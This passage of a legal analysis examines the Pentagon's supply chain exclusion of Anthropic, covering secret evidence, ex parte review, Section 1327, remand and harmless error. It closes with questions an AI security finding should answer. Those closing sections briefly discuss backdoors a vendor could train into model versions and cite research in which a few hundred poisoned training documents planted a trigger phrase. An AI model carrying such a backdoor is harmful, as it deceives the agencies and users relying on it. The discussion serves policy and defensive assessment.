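If the Pentagon had sent Anthropic the memo on March 2 and allowed ten days for a reply, Anthropic would have described how the military receives, tests and installs Claude. Michael would then have had to drop his main argument or find evidence for it, and Hegseth would have based his decision on the remaining concern, about future versions. If he had still excluded the company, he could have explained in his papers why testing would not catch a harmful change. The government would have needed Michael's two declarations much less. Anthropic's engineering evidence would have been in the administrative record from the start, so the courts would not have had to decide whether they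 could consider it.

Because of the record rule, companies also benefit from replying early. A company that knows what the agency is relying on can send the right evidence, in the right form, while it can still be considered. DJI submitted its sworn statement about its state investor too late.

Early notice can correct a factual mistake, but it would not have settled whether the Pentagon could tolerate Anthropic's contract terms, which the two sides had already discussed in months of email. An agency that has made up its mind may also use the reply mainly to write a memo that a court will uphold. Even so, the company's answer would be in the file, and a judge could see whether the agency had addressed it.

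### The risk of warning a hostile supplier

The main objection to advance notice is that a dangerous supplier could use the time to copy data it still has access to, plant malicious code, delete logs or move its assets to a new company under another name. The Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing* (1974), which allowed officials to seize a yacht under a forfeiture law without warning because its owner could have moved, hidden or destroyed it. The danger is real with an AI developer that runs its model on its own servers and receives the government's prompts, since a few hours might be enough to do serious damage.

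The objection that a warning could provoke sabotage was weak in Anthropic's case. The company could not reach the copies of Claude on classified networks, and Hegseth had threatened the designation three days before he announced it. Officials who feared sabotage would hardly have given that warning. Anthropic learned from it what the penalty would be but not the security case against the company. It therefore could not correct the government's mistake, even though it had time to do harm if it wanted to.

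When a supplier can do damage, the government can often cut off its access and stop installing its updates at once, then send it the unclassified evidence and wait for a reply before making a formal finding. The supplier would lose some business in the meantime, but it would not yet be officially labeled a security risk. If even a temporary cutoff would tip off a foreign intelligence service, the government would have to explain that danger specifically, and it could give the details to the judge alone.

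## How courts use evidence the company cannot see

In ex parte, in camera review, the government gives evidence to the judge alone. American courts treat this as an exception. In *Abourezk v. Reagan* (1986), a case about the State Department's refusal of visas to foreign speakers, Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then on the D.C. Circuit, wrote that safeguarding each side's access to the evidence is "a hallmark of our adversary system." Security determinations are one of the exceptions, which Congress has written into several statutes.

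The procedure lets a judge check a decision that the government could not defend in public without exposing a source. But the company, which often knows best whether the evidence is wrong, cannot point out errors in evidence it cannot see.

### From the agency's file to the judge

The agency first prepares two versions of the record: a public version for the company, with the classified passages blacked out, and a complete version for the court, in a sealed annex. The government's lawyers do the same with their arguments. In the TikTok case, the Department of Justice filed the *Public Redacted Brief for Respondent* (2024), and the judges received a fuller version.

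A court security officer arranges the annex's delivery and storage outside the courts' electronic filing system. Federal judges may read classified material because of their office, but their law clerks need clearances, and everyone works with it in secure rooms. The Federal Judicial Center's *Keeping Government Secrets*, a guide for judges, describes ex parte presentation as one of several protective procedures, along with protective orders and limits on what the government must hand over. A judge can question the government's lawyers about the annex in a closed hearing that the company's lawyers cannot attend.

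If the decision depends on the annex, the judge can write a public opinion with a sealed supplement, or publish a single opinion with passages blacked out after the government has checked it for secrets. The D.C. Circuit took the second approach in *Latif v. Obama* (2011), a case about a Yemeni prisoner at Guantánamo Bay. The judges disagreed about whether to trust an intelligence report of what he had told interrogators, and so much of the published opinions is blacked out that outsiders cannot fully follow the argument.

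### What Section 1327 requires

For exclusions under Section 4713, Congress set out the procedure in the U.S. Code's *Title 41—Public Contracts*. Section 1327 lets the government include five kinds of information in the record that it "shall" submit "only to the court ex parte and in camera":

1. classified information;
2. sensitive security information, a category from transportation security rules;
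3. privileged law enforcement information;
4. information from surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA);
5. information that any other law protects or makes privileged.

Only the first category is necessarily classified. The others let the government rely on some unclassified material that the company cannot see. In ordinary litigation, a party that claims a privilege over a document usually cannot also use it to support its case.

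Normally, the government must tell people when it plans to use information from FISA surveillance against them, and they can ask a judge to suppress it. Section 1327 removes both protections, so an AI company might never learn that the case against it was based partly on intercepted messages.

Under the statute, the court must keep the annex under seal, and "in no event shall such information be released to the petitioner" or to the public. After the last appeal, the court must return the record and every copy to the government. This protects sources, but a judge in a later case could not check the old annex without asking the government for it.

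Section 1327 neither requires nor forbids the government to write an unclassified summary of the annex. A summary without the secret details would not contain the information the statute protects, so the court could probably ask for one.

The wording also affects how much evidence the government needs. The D.C. Circuit may overturn an exclusion that lacks substantial support in the record "or in classified information submitted to the court." The government could argue that "or" makes the classified material enough by itself, even if the public record contains almost nothing.

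Section 3252 has no similar procedure, so a trial judge reviewing an exclusion under it would have to rely on precedent and her general powers. For export controls, by contrast, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Judicial review of agency action* allows the government to submit classified information ex parte and in camera if the decision rested on it even in part, although few challenges reach that stage.

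Congress's approval matters because of *Greene v. McElroy* (1959). William Greene, an engineer and executive at a company that made products for the Navy, lost his security clearance, and with it his job, because of statements from informants he could not question. The Supreme Court ruled for him because neither Congress nor the president had clearly authorized the government to decide such cases on hidden evidence. Section 1327 supplies the authorization that was missing in *Greene*.

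It is still uncertain whether the Constitution allows a decision that depends on secret evidence. In its 2010 ruling on the People's Mojahedin, the D.C. Circuit noted that it had never had to decide that question in a terrorist listing case, because the public evidence had always been enough.

### The state secrets privilege

The government can also try to keep evidence out of a case altogether by claiming the state secrets privilege. In ex parte review, the judge can rely on the secret evidence, but when the privilege applies, neither side can use it.

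The leading case is *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). In 1948 a B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret electronic equipment, and three civilian observers were among the dead. Their widows sued and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The government refused to show it even to the trial judge. The Supreme Court held that to withhold such evidence, the head of the department must formally claim a privilege after personally considering the matter, and the judge must decide whether there is a reasonable danger of exposing military secrets. But a judge who is convinced of the danger should not insist on reading the document. The justices upheld the claim without reading the report.

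In 2000 a daughter of one of the dead men found the declassified report. It contained little about the secret equipment, but it stated that the plane had not been safe to fly because the Air Force had not installed heat shields that its own orders required. The families asked the courts to reopen the case and lost. The justices had accepted a claim that they could have checked by reading the report, although a defender of the ruling could say that the government feared disclosing details about the bomber itself.

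In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), the Court applied the privilege to facts that many people already knew. Abu Zubaydah, a Guantánamo prisoner, wanted two former CIA contractors to testify about his treatment at a secret prison in Poland. The European Court of Human Rights had found that the CIA held him there. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that the government could still block the testimony, because confirmation from CIA insiders would damage its relationships with foreign intelligence services. Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented, arguing that judges should not ignore what they know as citizens.

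The privilege can also affect military contractors. In 1991 the Navy canceled a contract for the A-12 stealth aircraft, blaming the manufacturers for delays. The companies said the government had withheld information they needed about stealth technology. The government claimed the privilege, so the courts could not try that defense. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), the Supreme Court left both sides where they had stood when the lawsuit began, so the government could not recover money it had already paid and the companies could not collect more.

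An agency defending a security determination wants the judge to rely on its evidence, so it would usually prefer ex parte review to claiming the state secrets privilege. Claiming the privilege would remove the evidence from the case and might leave the decision with nothing to support it. The privilege is more useful against a company that claims retaliation and asks for officials' emails. Section 1327 expressly preserves the government's other privileges, so the government could support an exclusion with a sealed annex and claim the privilege over documents that might undermine the exclusion.

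### Secret reasons and the Chenery rule

Secret reasons can satisfy the Chenery rule, since a classified memo that a secretary signs on the day of the decision can show his reasons at the time. Judge Garcia appears to have accepted this in DJI's case, since the ruling left Judge Friedman free to read the blacked-out explanation.

A sealed annex serves only part of the rule's purpose. It can stop the agency from changing its reasons during the lawsuit, as long as the judge knows when officials wrote them. But the public cannot hold officials to account for reasons it has never read. The company hasn't read them either, so it cannot argue that a memo is incomplete or that its author invented the danger, and the judge has to look for those problems without an opposing party's help.

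The judge's main protection is an agency official's certification of what is in the record, usually with an index. The index can give the documents' dates without disclosing their contents. In the Anthropic litigation, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited the government's index for the date of the Michael memo. A certification made after the lawsuit starts is weaker evidence than the documents' own dates, because the person signing it already knows what the agency needs to prove. The certification can also come late. According to the D.C. Circuit docket, the government filed its certified index on April 23, the day after Anthropic filed its opening brief.

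A judge who doubts a sealed annex can order the agency to say under oath who compiled it and when, or to hand over drafts and the electronic files, whose creation dates are harder to alter than the date typed on a memo. She can also ask whether the agency left out documents that weighed against its decision. That question matters most under Section 1327, which defines the record narrowly, because the company cannot check a sealed annex for omissions.

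Courts often presume that officials did their paperwork properly. In *Latif*, the D.C. Circuit majority presumed that the interrogator had accurately recorded what the prisoner said, but not that the statement was true. Judge David Tatel objected in dissent that the report was produced by a chaotic process near a battlefield. The presumption is harder to justify when the other side cannot see the document, because rebutting the presumption usually requires evidence.

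An agency might also classify an embarrassing document after someone has sued. Executive Order 13526 partly guards against this. If a person has already requested a document under the Freedom of Information Act, an agency may classify it only under the direction of a senior official, one document at a time. The order does not require this for documents that a company seeks in a lawsuit. But a classified document must carry markings that identify who classified it and why, so a judge can ask whether the markings date from the decision being challenged or from the litigation.

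A record made in good faith can also be wrong. In 2004 an FBI agent misunderstood the instructions on a form and marked the wrong boxes, which put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, on the No Fly List. She sued in 2006, and the government fought for years to keep the reasons secret. The agent learned of his mistake when her lawyers questioned him in 2013, and Judge William Alsup ruled for her the next year in *Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security*. A judge who had read only the form would have seen a genuine, correctly dated document that recommended putting her on the list.

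The Michael memo's claim that Anthropic could disable Claude could have caused the same problem. If the Pentagon had classified the memo, Judge Lin would have read the claim without Anthropic's response, and she might well have believed it. She learned the claim was wrong because the government filed the entire administrative record on the public docket, as her court recorded, and Anthropic's engineers could answer it. The record has more than 1,500 pages, and fewer than 50 of them are papers on the designation, including Michael's two later declarations.

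The government hinted at further evidence about the questioned military operation, though its lawyer would not give details in public. Section 1327 allowed the government to show those details to the D.C. Circuit judges, but that court's docket lists no sealed or ex parte filing. The majority still counted the dispute over the operation in the government's favor.

### Courts that decided without the secret evidence

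Judges often avoid these problems by first checking whether the public evidence is enough. In the TikTok case, the government's sealed filings included statements by intelligence officials. In its *TTI v. Garland Petitioners Emergency Motion for Injunction* (2024), TikTok asked the court to keep the law from taking effect during its appeal and complained that the government's defense had relied on "significant ex parte submissions."

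In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2024), TikTok tried to keep classified evidence out of the case. As an alternative, it proposed that the D.C. Circuit appoint a special master, an outside person who would help the judges deal with the material. Lawfare reported that the court rejected the request and decided the case on the public filings. On that basis, the court upheld the law TikTok was challenging.

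The Supreme Court did the same in January 2025. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, wrote separately that he was pleased the Court had not considered the classified evidence. He wrote that efforts to bring secret evidence into court "present obvious constitutional concerns," and he quoted *Greene* on a person's right to see the evidence against him and show that it is untrue. No other justice joined his opinion, so it binds no one, but it suggests that he might question Section 1327.

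*China Telecom (Americas) Corp. v. FCC* (2022) is a closer guide to supply chain cases because it involved an agency's decision. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had revoked the company's permission to carry phone and data traffic to and from the United States. It found that the Chinese government, which ultimately owned the company, could exploit the company's American network, and that the company had misled officials about matters such as where it kept customer records. The FCC also had classified evidence, but the D.C. Circuit upheld the revocation on the unclassified evidence alone.

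The Chenery rule allowed the court to uphold the decision on the public evidence alone because the FCC had treated that evidence as sufficient and the classified evidence as further support. If the FCC had said that it was persuaded only by both together, a court relying on the public evidence alone would have been upholding the decision on a ground the agency had not given. An agency that wants to avoid a dispute over secret evidence therefore has a reason to state, when it decides, whether the public evidence alone would justify the decision.

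The same dispute shows how Section 1327's FISA exception works. Some of the evidence against China Telecom came from surveillance, and the government had to ask a trial judge to confirm that it had collected that evidence lawfully. The company asked to see the surveillance materials and lost. After the main ruling, the D.C. Circuit threw out that judgment because the question no longer mattered. A company excluded under Section 4713 would not even get this separate review.

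Deciding on public evidence is fairer to the company, which can then answer everything in the opinion. But judges may still have read the annex, and nobody outside the court can tell whether it influenced them. The approach also works only when the public evidence is good enough, and judges who defer to the government reach that conclusion more easily. In *TikTok*, the justices needed only a reasonable inference about what China might do. If they had demanded proof that China had already used the app to spy, they might have had to look at the sealed evidence.

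### Helping the company answer

An unclassified summary is the simplest tool. In the case of Al Haramain, the Oregon charity that had to guess at the accusations against it, the Ninth Circuit accepted that the Treasury could use classified evidence. But it held that the Treasury should have tried to reduce the unfairness, for example by giving the charity a summary or letting a lawyer with a clearance read the material. The court acknowledged that both might be impossible in some cases, and it found the error harmless in this one.

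Challenges to the No Fly List show how much the government can leave out of a summary. Koppuzha (2017) describes a judgment that required the government to tell people they were on the list and why, but not to give them a hearing. In *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), the Ninth Circuit upheld the revised procedures for four people who had received partial summaries. A summary is useful if it is specific enough to answer. For example, a company's engineers could check the claim "Your model receives updates from a server in another country", but they could not check "Officials have concerns about your model's integrity".

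Lawyers with security clearances can test secret evidence for clients who cannot see it. Lawyers for Guantánamo prisoners have done this for years. They read the material in a secure office and argue about it in closed court, but they may not discuss it with their clients. The government decides who has a need to know, so judges have little power to give a lawyer access over its objection. Section 1327 makes access even harder to get, because it requires the government to submit the material only to the court.

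A judge can also appoint her own expert. *The Washington Post* had requested thousands of pages about the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran, and in 1988 the D.C. Circuit refused to stop a trial judge from using a special master with a security clearance to help him review them. In AI cases, a technical expert might help more than a lawyer, because few judges could tell from a classified test report whether a strange output shows a hidden backdoor or an ordinary error. But an expert who works for the judge does not speak for the company, and few people have both the technical knowledge and a clearance.

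### Britain's special advocates

Britain has gone further by giving the excluded person a representative in the closed hearing. One of the government's law officers appoints a special advocate, a barrister with a security clearance, who reads the secret evidence and argues against the government. Parliament created the role for immigration cases in 1997, after the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the previous system, in which a panel advised ministers in secret, did not protect people facing deportation.

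In *Al Rawi v. Security Service* (2011), a lawsuit by former Guantánamo prisoners, the UK Supreme Court held that judges could not create closed trials for ordinary civil claims without Parliament's approval. Parliament gave that approval in the Justice and Security Act 2013. A judge may now allow closed proceedings if a party would otherwise have to disclose material that would damage national security, and if secrecy serves "the fair and effective administration of justice." The judge must consider ordering a summary for the excluded side but does not have to order one.

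The excluded party can talk freely with the special advocate until the advocate reads the secret material. After that, the advocate needs the judge's permission to discuss the case with the party, and the government can object. In a case like Anthropic's, the company could have explained beforehand how the military receives and installs Claude, and the advocate would probably have seen the error in the Michael memo. But if the secret evidence had been a claim that an engineer met a foreign agent on a particular day, the advocate could not have asked the company where the engineer was that day without permission.

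The advocates have been among the system's harshest critics. When the government proposed the 2013 law, 57 of the 69 special advocates signed a response calling closed procedures "inherently unfair." They said that they could not in practice call witnesses, that asking permission to speak to the client would reveal their thinking to the government, and that the government often disclosed material late. Their criticism is persuasive because they had seen the secret evidence and knew how often they could use it. A supporter of the law could answer that without a closed procedure, many of these claims would have ended before any judge examined the evidence.

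Ministers must report to Parliament each year on the British government's use of the procedure. They counted five applications in the first year and roughly a dozen a year over the next few. The reports also count the judgments, but not the cases in which a special advocate changed the result, so they give little indication of how well the procedure works.

The law required an independent review of its first five years, which ended in June 2018. Ministers did not appoint the reviewer, the retired High Court judge Sir Duncan Ouseley, until 2021, and they published his report in November 2022. He thought that the courts needed the procedure and that it was broadly working, but recommended better support for special advocates and better access to earlier closed judgments. Without that access, lawyers in later cases may not know that a secret ruling has set a precedent.

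British judges have also found that secret evidence can be less important than the government says. In 2009 the Treasury barred British financial companies from dealing with Bank Mellat, a large Iranian bank, over alleged links to Iran's nuclear program. The UK Supreme Court reluctantly held its first closed hearing in 2013 because the government said the justices needed to read a secret judgment from a lower court. Lord Neuberger, the court's president, wrote afterward that nothing in that judgment could have affected their reasoning. The court set the restrictions aside, partly because the Treasury had not justified singling out one bank for a risk that other Iranian banks also posed. Judge Lin made a similar objection about black-box models.

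| Tool | Who reads the secret evidence? | What can the company do? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclassified summary | The judge | Answer whatever the summary reveals | The government writes it and may make it vague |
| Cleared counsel | The judge and the company's lawyer | Have its own lawyer argue about the evidence | The lawyer cannot check the facts with the client, and the government controls access |
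| Court-appointed expert | The judge and the expert | Sometimes suggest questions or candidates | The expert does not represent the company |
| Special advocate | The judge and a cleared barrister | Brief the advocate before the advocate reads the evidence | The two can rarely communicate afterward |

### Kadi II and the burden of proof

The European Union's highest court has dealt with secret evidence partly by deciding which side loses when the government withholds it. In October 2001 a United Nations committee put Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of people linked to al-Qaeda, and the EU froze his assets. The court struck down the freeze in 2008 because nobody had told him why he was on the list. The European Commission then sent him a short summary of the committee's reasons, considered his reply and kept the freeze.

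In its second ruling, *Commission v. Kadi* (2013), known as *Kadi II*, the Court of Justice held that European judges must check whether such a decision has "a sufficiently solid factual basis." The authorities must show that their reasons are well founded, and the listed person does not have to disprove them. At least one reason must be sufficiently detailed, supported by evidence and enough by itself to justify the listing. If the authorities withhold evidence from the judges, the judges must decide without it.

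In Kadi's case, the court accepted that security may prevent the authorities from showing evidence to the person concerned. The judges then read the evidence themselves and consider whether giving the person a summary would be enough. They must also decide how much the secrecy reduces the weight of the evidence, since the person could not challenge it. Most of the reasons against Kadi were specific enough for him to answer, and he denied them in detail, but the authorities had produced no evidence for them. He won, although the UN had removed him from its sanctions list the year before.

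Kadi would have faced a harder test in an American court, where a single news article was enough to support the finding about DJI's subsidies. American courts also have no general rule that evidence counts for less because the other side could not see it. A judge may give a sealed annex less weight for that reason, but Section 1327 does not require her to.

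## Repairing a badly explained decision

When a court rejects an agency's reasons, the agency can usually try again. It may still have the power to reach the same result, and its officials may have had a good reason that they never wrote down. The agency can lawfully add reasons by reconsidering the decision when the company asks, by explaining its original grounds more fully, or by making a new decision. These routes differ in what the agency may add and what a court can then review.

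### Reconsideration at the company's request

A company that asks an agency to reconsider a decision can submit evidence it had no chance to submit before. In *ICC v. Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers* (1987), a dispute over which crews could run trains after a railroad merger, the Supreme Court held that if an agency reopens a matter and issues a new order, a court can review that order in full, even if it only confirms the old one. If the agency refuses to reopen, a court can review the refusal only when the company offered new evidence or pointed to changed circumstances. A company that argues only that the first decision was wrong has to challenge that decision in court instead.

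A request for reconsideration can also delay the lawsuit. Under D.C. Circuit precedent, a decision is not final for a company that has asked the agency to reconsider it, so a court petition filed while the request is pending is premature. This became a problem for Anthropic, which had petitioned in March, because Hegseth did not rule on its request until June 3. MLex's *US DoD rejects reconsideration of Anthropic supply chain risk determination* (2026) reports that the government urged the judges not to dismiss the case, since everyone had "already invested substantial resources" in it. According to Miller's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (2026), Anthropic agreed that the court could still decide the case but complained that the government should have told it about the refusal sooner. The company's second petition presumably challenged the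 refusal itself.

### A fuller explanation of the original reasons

A court that finds an explanation inadequate can send the decision back to the agency (a remand). The agency may then explain its original grounds more fully, but under *Regents* it may not add new ones.

If Judge Lin had sent the Section 3252 designation back for a fuller explanation, the Pentagon could have explained why its testing would miss a harmful change in a new version of Claude, because the Michael memo had already raised that risk. Its argument about subcontractors would have been a closer question. Hegseth said in March that no milder measure would work, and he may have been thinking of subcontractors, but the memo did not mention them.

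An agency can ask the court for a voluntary remand without first losing the case, but it must intend to reconsider the challenged decision. In *Limnia v. Department of Energy* (2017), the D.C. Circuit held that a remand was improper because the department had offered only to let a company reapply for federal loans.

Courts do not give agencies unlimited attempts to explain a decision. The Securities and Exchange Commission suspended two accountants from practicing before it, and in *Checkosky v. SEC* (1994) the D.C. Circuit sent the case back because it could not tell what standard of misconduct the agency had applied. The agency's second explanation was no clearer, and in 1998 the court ordered it to drop the case. A judge would probably hesitate to do that if the agency were warning of sabotage.

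### A new decision on a new record

An agency that has found new evidence, or wants to rely on a reason it left out, has to make a new decision. The leading example is *Biden v. Texas* (2022), about asylum seekers whom the government made wait in Mexico. Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas ended that policy in June 2021, and a federal judge in Texas set the decision aside in August. On October 29, while the appeal was pending, Mayorkas withdrew his June memo and ended the policy again, this time with a 39-page explanation.

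The Fifth Circuit refused to treat the October memo as a separate decision because it thought Mayorkas had only added reasons to the old one. The Supreme Court disagreed. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the department had chosen to start over, so the ban on post hoc rationalization did not apply to its new reasons.

Starting over also opened the new reasons to challenge. The Supreme Court did not decide whether the October explanation was adequate, and in December 2022 the Texas judge suspended the October decision too because he thought it was probably arbitrary.

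The Pentagon used the same method when it removed and relisted Hesai, the lidar maker, on October 15, 2024. The removal ended the January decision, so the Pentagon could rely on evidence it had gathered since. Hesai had sued over the January listing five months earlier, and it now had to argue against a different record. The relisting did not break the Chenery rule, because the Pentagon gave its new reasons when it made the new decision. In August 2026, however, the D.C. Circuit faulted the Pentagon for not hearing from Hesai before relisting it.

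Relisting gives an honest agency a way to correct itself, and it is sensible for a court to judge the best current case against a company rather than an outdated memo. But relisting also lets an agency lawfully do what *Regents* tried to prevent, which is to change its reasons after the company has prepared its answer. Hesai has been disputing its status since March 2024 against three successive Pentagon decisions to list it, the latest in June 2026.

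### When a court may uphold a flawed decision

The APA tells courts to take "due account" of "the rule of prejudicial error," usually called harmless error, because sending a case back to the agency wastes time if the mistake made no difference. The Chenery rule weighs against excusing errors this way, because a judge who says the agency would have done the same thing anyway is often making the agency's decision herself.

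The Supreme Court has allowed an exception when it is obvious what the agency would do. In *NLRB v. Wyman-Gordon* (1969), the National Labor Relations Board had ordered a company to give unions a list of its employees, relying on a rule it had adopted improperly. The Court still enforced the order. Justice Abe Fortas wrote for four justices that there was "not the slightest uncertainty" about what the Board would do, and that *Chenery* did not require a "ping-pong game" between courts and agencies.

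In *Calcutt v. FDIC* (2023), the Supreme Court showed how narrow that exception was. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) had fined Harry Calcutt, the head of a Michigan bank, $125,000 and barred him from banking over a group of bad loans. The Sixth Circuit found that the agency had misunderstood the law in two ways, partly by misjudging which losses it could blame on him, but upheld the penalties because it thought the evidence supported them. The Supreme Court reversed without hearing argument. The law did not require the FDIC to punish Calcutt, and the choice of penalty depended on many facts that the agency had to weigh itself, so the Sixth Circuit should have sent the case back to the agency.

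The Fifth Circuit then went further in a case about e-cigarettes. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had told companies that their plans to keep flavored products away from children would matter, but it rejected two companies' applications without reading the plans. The agency argued that the plans would not have changed the result. The court replied that, under *Calcutt*, an error is harmless only if the law would have required the agency to reach the same result.

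In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion* (2025), a unanimous Supreme Court held that this reading of *Calcutt* was too broad. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that courts must apply the APA's harmless error rule as well as the remand rule. As examples of harmless error, he mentioned a single unsound finding among many and a mistake that clearly had no bearing on the procedure or the outcome. The Court left the Fifth Circuit to decide whether the FDA's own error was harmless.

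The Court has not said exactly how to distinguish these two cases. A judge can safely uphold a flawed decision if the law required the result, but that never applies in a supply chain case, because both statutes say that the Pentagon "may" exclude a supplier. She can also uphold it if the agency gave a separate reason that was enough by itself, or if the mistake clearly did not influence the decision. Relying only on a prediction that determined officials would do the same thing again is much riskier, because almost every agency could make that argument and stubborn officials would benefit from it most.

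The burden of proof can decide a close case. In *Shinseki v. Sanders* (2009), a case about veterans' benefits, the Supreme Court held that whoever challenges an agency's decision normally has to show that an error in it caused harm. A company can meet this burden by describing what it would have told the agency, but it can seldom prove that the agency would have been persuaded. Nicholas Bagley argued in "Remedial Restraint in Administrative Law" (2017) that judges set aside agency decisions too readily over harmless errors.

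### Two rulings on Anthropic

The government argued in both of Anthropic's cases that any mistakes were harmless. In the California case, the mistakes included Hegseth's failure to discuss milder measures and the use of a risk assessment from the wrong office. The government pointed out that Hegseth was committed to his decision and that Congress had not asked for more information. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California required the government to show that the errors clearly did not affect the process or the result. Judge Lin found that Hegseth might have changed his mind if he had been better informed, and that the congressional committees' silence did not show what they would have done with a proper notice. Quoting *Hesai*, she wrote that a court "cannot presume" an earlier reply would have had no effect.

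In the other case, the alleged error was the lack of advance notice under Section 4713. By the time the judges ruled, Hegseth's refusal had ended the exchange that began with the March 19 notice. Bot Mutiny quotes the majority's conclusion that Anthropic had "already mounted a failed challenge" and so could no longer show that the lack of an earlier hearing had harmed it.

The two rulings are more consistent than they look. The Pentagon never took the steps that Judge Lin considered, so she could only have guessed what difference they would have made, whereas the D.C. Circuit considered a step that the Pentagon took late and knew how Hegseth had responded. That also distinguishes *Hesai*, where the Pentagon made its October listing final before the company could answer the new evidence. On this point the majority's decision fits *Wages and White Lion* reasonably well.

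But the majority's reasoning could make the statute's notice rule almost unenforceable. An agency could exclude a supplier without warning, hear from it a few weeks later, refuse to change its mind, and then argue in court that its refusal proves the error was harmless. If the agency did change its mind, the supplier would have nothing left to sue over. Congress required notice before the decision in ordinary cases, and the majority gave Anthropic no remedy for not receiving it.

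### Can the same official cure the error?

The value of the June 3 refusal depends on whether Hegseth was still open to persuasion. An official may properly review his own decision. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Supreme Court allowed a state medical board to investigate a doctor and then judge him, because courts presume that officials are honest. Section 4713 also provides for an agency head who acts urgently to hear from the supplier afterward. Reconsideration would be pointless if it never counted when the same person did it.

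Courts have objected when officials publicly commit themselves to an outcome. In *Cinderella Career and Finishing Schools v. FTC* (1970), the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission had given a speech that seemed to criticize a charm school's advertising while the agency was still deciding the case against it. The D.C. Circuit threw out the agency's order because an outside observer might conclude that the chairman had already made up his mind. The FTC case was a formal proceeding with stricter rules than a supply chain exclusion. Still, Hegseth said much more in his February 27 post than the chairman had in his speech, and he ended by calling the decision final. In California, the government's lawyers wrote that "there is no doubt about the Secretary's commitment to his course of action." They meant this as a defense, but it is a good reason to doubt that Anthropic's reply could have persuaded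 him.

So a refusal by the same official should not cure an error automatically. A court could reasonably give it weight if the official addressed the company's best evidence and dropped any claim it disproved. For Hegseth, that would have meant acknowledging that Anthropic could not switch off a copy of Claude in military hands and explaining why the risk in later versions was enough on its own. He could also have asked someone outside the contract dispute, such as the under secretary for intelligence, to assess Anthropic's reply.

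Even a sincere second look cannot repair every kind of mistake, as Judge Lin's findings about the Section 3252 designation show.

| Problem she found | Could a new decision repair it? |
|---|---|
| No discussion of less intrusive measures | Yes, if Hegseth considered them and sent Congress a proper notice |
| Risk assessment from the wrong office | Yes, with an assessment from the intelligence office or a change to the regulation |
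| No chance to respond in advance | Yes, if the Pentagon heard from Anthropic before deciding again |
| Mistaken fear that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation | Only by dropping the claim and relying on another ground |
| Conduct outside the law's definition of a supply chain risk | Not with a better memo; the Pentagon would need new facts or a higher court's reversal |
| Retaliation for speech | Only with convincing proof that the Pentagon would have made the decision without the speech |

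### What happens to the decision in the meantime

When a court finds an error that matters, it can cancel the decision (called vacatur) or leave it in force while the agency reconsiders. In *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993), a dispute over license fees, the D.C. Circuit said the choice depends on how serious the errors are and how much disruption cancellation would cause. The Ninth Circuit uses nearly the same test. It once left a flawed environmental approval in place because canceling it would have stopped work on a power plant and risked blackouts.

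The government asked Judge Lin to send the designation back without canceling it. She refused because the errors were serious and the government had not shown that cancellation would do any harm, even after her injunction had blocked the designation for five months. She also distinguished *Hesai* and the cases about the Iranian opposition groups, because the D.C. Circuit had found only procedural errors in those cases, whereas Anthropic had shown that the law did not cover its conduct.

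Leaving a decision in force protects the government when a dangerous product might otherwise return to its systems. But the company remains officially labeled a threat, and the agency has little reason to fix its explanation quickly. Judge Raymond Randolph argued in the *Checkosky* case that the practice is unlawful because the APA says a court "shall" set aside arbitrary decisions. Most courts have not accepted his view.

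Judge Lin also granted a permanent injunction. The Supreme Court had said in *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010) that a court should not add an injunction if vacatur is enough. Lin found that vacatur was not enough for Anthropic, since canceling the designation would not stop agencies from resuming the president's ban or retaliating in some new way. She refused to delay the injunction for even a week, but she left the government free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully. An agency that only wants a different AI supplier can therefore switch without repairing its explanation, as long as it is not punishing speech.

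None of this affected the Section 4713 exclusion, as the government pointed out in its September 3 letter to the D.C. Circuit. When the court upheld that exclusion three weeks later, the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, according to Bot Mutiny. The Pentagon therefore has little reason to repair the Section 3252 designation unless the full court or the Supreme Court sets aside the Section 4713 exclusion.

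## What an adequate explanation would contain

Fixing a badly explained security finding takes months, so an agency does better to explain it properly the first time. The statutes give officials little guidance, since a Secretary can draft the written determination that the U.S. Code requires by copying the law's words. The D.C. Circuit's reading of Section 4713 has made the explanation more important. CCIA quotes Judge Henderson's complaint that, under this reading, a contractor willing to enforce its restrictions poses "not only a risk but a certainty of manipulating a covered article." If the definition covers nearly every AI developer, officials need to explain why they excluded a particular one.

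An AI security finding should answer six questions:

1. What could the vendor do to the model before delivery, and what can it still do afterward?
2. Who decides when to install a new version?
3. What did testers look for, and what could their tests have missed?
4. Is the risk greater than with the models the agency would use instead?
5. Which milder measures did officials consider, and why would each one fail?
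6. Who made the assessment, and when?

The Michael memo was wrong about what Anthropic could do to a delivered model, and it did not discuss testing or milder measures.

### What the vendor can do

The answer depends mostly on where the model runs. Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download, which makes it an open-weight model. Others deliver a copy to the customer or keep the model on their own servers.

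| Where the model runs | Can the vendor read the prompts? | Can the vendor change it or shut it off? | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor's servers | Usually, unless technical controls prevent it | Yes, at any time | Stolen data, sudden changes or loss of service |
| A closed government network | No | Only through a new version that the agency installs | Something the vendor trains into the next version |
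| The agency's own computers, from downloaded open weights | No | No | Something hidden in the weights before the agency downloaded them |

Officials should also explain whom they suspect, because the vendor is not always the culprit. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to make a model produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. The number stayed about the same for larger models, though the largest had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model, and gibberish is easier to plant than sabotage. An agency that fears an outsider has poisoned a vendor's data might ask for better checks on the data, but it would need a new supplier if it distrusted the vendor itself.

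Officials who decide against keeping the current version without updates should estimate how long that version would remain useful and what the agency would lose by keeping it.

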